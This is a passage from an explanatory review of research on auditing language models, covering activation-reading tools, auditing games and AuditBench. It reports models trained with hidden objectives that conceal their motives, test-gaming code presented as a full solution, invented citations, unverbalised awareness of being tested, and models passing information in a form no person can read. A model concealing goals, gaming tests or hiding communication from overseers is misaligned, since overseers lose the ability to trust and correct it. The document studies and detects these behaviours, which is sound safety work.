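Unlike fidelity, which compares outputs, FVE compares activations inside the network, so a reconstruction can score well and still lack the detail that decides the model's next word. FVE also scores the verbaliser and reconstructor as a pair. A person who reads a rule list has the whole surrogate, but a person who reads a description may not get the same information from it as the reconstructor does, even when FVE is high.

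In some early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser's text degenerated into gibberish while FVE kept rising. The two models were passing information in a form that no person could read. To look for milder versions of this in the finished system, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got steadily worse during training, because nothing rewarded good prose.

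The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training even as FVE rose, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of the statements in a description are true. FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew should be there.

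### Faulty training data behind the Russian answers

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began to use it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

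This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from very slight cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so reading activations had led them to a fault that the model's owner could fix.

But they may not have needed the tool to think of the cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older language models and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The results were similar for three other cases from the same research, including the rigged calculator. The people who wrote these descriptions already knew the causes,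 which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to investigate first, and the early mentions of Russian were a good reason to start with the data.

### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them to shift the model's own activation at that one token:

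new activation = old activation + α × (size of old activation) × (difference / size of difference)

Here α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. Editing a rule is more predictable. When Kohler and colleagues replaced one reading in their six-test Pong policy, the program used the new reading every time.

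The rhyme test may have a simpler explanation, since adding the word "mouse" to a description might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and shifted the activation to match, odd answers became much more common. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured information that affected the choice. Still, small changes to the prompt could remove the original behaviour, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

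### Descriptions with false details

The descriptions regularly contain details that are not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and even the false statements usually had some connection to the text.

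Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a statement is true. True statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true statement usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true.

Auditors care most about statements that concern the model itself, such as whether it has registered that it is being tested. They cannot check these against the text, as they can with statements about the text. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer and did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

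To measure how often this happens, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. This flagged 16 percent of conversations in a test of destructive coding, 26 percent on a standard programming benchmark, and under 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested. These changes are good evidence that the measure responds to the model's awareness of being tested, but the percentages are only useful for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own written output did.

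Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical for an auditor to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A model with a hidden motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Unlike a real audit, the game has a known right answer. In an early game with human auditors, three of four teams found the flaw, which was a hidden objective.

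Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of objective. Its training text included documents about a made-up research paper that listed 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

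Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other tools for reading activations. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description that connected this to known biases in reward models.

This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. It also had help that a real auditor would lack, because the researchers chose to read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a related feature. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual preferences but never the connection to reward models. Reading activations helped the auditor find the reason behind the odd behaviours, but not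 significantly more of the behaviours themselves. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it did well with searches alone, and the descriptions added nothing.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one flaw gives little evidence of how useful it is in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides a much larger set, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

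There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from documents describing it and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against confessing and the other had stronger training. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 attempts:

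| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Imitating users, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

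The best tool needs no access to the model's internals. It gives the model the beginning of a document instead of a chat message and has the model continue the text. A second language model writes many such beginnings, and the investigator sees all the results.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders. Natural language autoencoders were not among them. On average, these five tools helped with only one kind of model:

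| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The 58.0 percent is also an average of results that varied widely. Text completion succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired a flaw can't tell which of these results applies.

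(Other ways to audit a model need neither activations nor rules. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up more easily. This separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.)

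### Evidence that investigators did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues checked the output of these tools separately and confirmed that several did produce relevant evidence. They give three reasons why the investigator often failed anyway.

When the investigator had to write its own beginnings for text completion, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of its attempts. When it could start the model's reply, it often chose words the model would have written anyway, which revealed nothing. Automatically written prompts solved much of this problem, so the 58.0 percent is partly due to the investigator having less work to do.

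Tools could also distract investigators. Investigators with Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up Petri's ideas. They missed behaviours they would probably have found by chatting with the model. Pushing activations towards honesty made some models report faults they didn't have, and investigators followed these false leads.

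The third reason is that recognising evidence for an idea is easier than thinking of the idea. When given an impossible programming problem, one model would write code that passed only the known tests and present it as a full solution. Investigators saw that the sparse autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and they asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but they did not check for the specific trick. People who read formal rules had similar trouble thinking of a losing plan.

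Reading activations could help a lot when the evidence pointed to a narrow topic. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator found it in 8 of 16. But with text completion and automatically written prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

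Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of raw tools. Their models may also be unusually easy to audit, since researchers deliberately gave each one a single flaw through brief training.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, searches a model's answers for something unexpected, then varies the prompt to find out what causes it.

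In one case, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. The input names caused most of these errors, since Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else.

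An explanation that identifies this cause should help a reader predict the effect of the change. The researchers therefore gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. Some agents had only this information. Others could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

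None of the tools helped. The researchers measured how often an agent rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. With Gemma as the target, the tools changed this rate by −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. Results were similar for agents running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the four researchers also worked on natural language autoencoders, and the fourth led the work on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to make the tools look bad.

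Much of the failure came from the tools' output, which usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour but almost never connected them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the text from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. A description of an activation is more like a list of the topics present at one moment, whereas a rule links a condition to an effect. Anyone can test the rule "If the inputs are called max and min, treat max as the top of the range" by changing the condition.

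This may also be why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted motive often appears in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes, and an auditor can notice it without knowing what causes what. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already visible in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of a changed prompt, because they can run the new prompt. They use the test as a stand-in for questions that experiments can't settle as cleanly, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. The test also covers only tools that read activations. Changing the activations might have revealed more, but the researchers ruled that out because it comes close to running the experiment itself.

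Researchers also tried asking the models to predict their own behaviour. Training a model on thousands of these experiments made it much better at this, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The first model therefore did not seem to be using any special access to its own activations.

### Neurons as small rules

A neuron in a language model becomes active in certain contexts and then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If researchers can describe both the contexts and what the neuron adds, they have a small rule, with a condition and an effect, that is part of the network rather than an approximation of it.

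For years, most researchers considered it hopeless to interpret a language model's activations. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons understandable. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate these concepts.

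Cammarata now thinks that most of the apparent mixtures consist of related topics. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated. This supports the estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, although anyone can find some connection between two topics if they look hard enough.

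Testing predictions is more convincing than counting jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would become active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy because almost any random passage is obviously wrong for a neuron that responds to, say, Colorado. A harder test would use passages that mention Colorado but leave the neuron inactive, like the lookalike cases that Tang and colleagues use to test an agent's rules. The study also describes a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and an auditor may care most about rare cases like this.

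Shone and Dunlap found it helpful to look at what a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, but its effect is the same each time. Shone and Dunlap read these effects with a method called the J-lens, which translates a layer's numbers into the words they make more likely. The J-lens also has faults, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that works better largely because it discards the parts that give poor readings.

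*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than individual neurons did. This may not hold for newer networks. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons of another early image network to its design, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to understand after ordinary improvements to that design.

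Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a behaviour through neurons takes no more components than tracing it through the features of a sparse autoencoder, so an auditor can skip training the autoencoder. The other tools are still useful because they read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts probably share space in the residual stream but not in the neurons, so a model could have readable neurons even if its residual stream is unreadable.

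The evidence makes it plausible that most neurons in current language models have a meaning that a person can state, but stating those meanings does not turn the model into a readable set of rules. Tigges and colleagues could switch off 92.2 percent of the neurons they measured on each token and make the model's predictions only 2.9 percent worse, but they left out one group of neurons that is always on. Counting that group, inneratom-ai estimates that the model needs about 12 percent of its active neurons to keep its predictions from getting worse by more than the same limit. Knowledge is also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although most of those neurons concerned something related to the fact.

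An auditor can read less by comparing a modified model with its original version and looking only at the neurons that changed. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find hidden behaviours in their second article. It requires access to both versions. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than searching for keywords but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already knows what to look for should therefore probably train a classifier.

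Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models gave fewer correct answers on a standard test, as intended. But most of the tested methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. An auditor who relied on the test scores alone could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.
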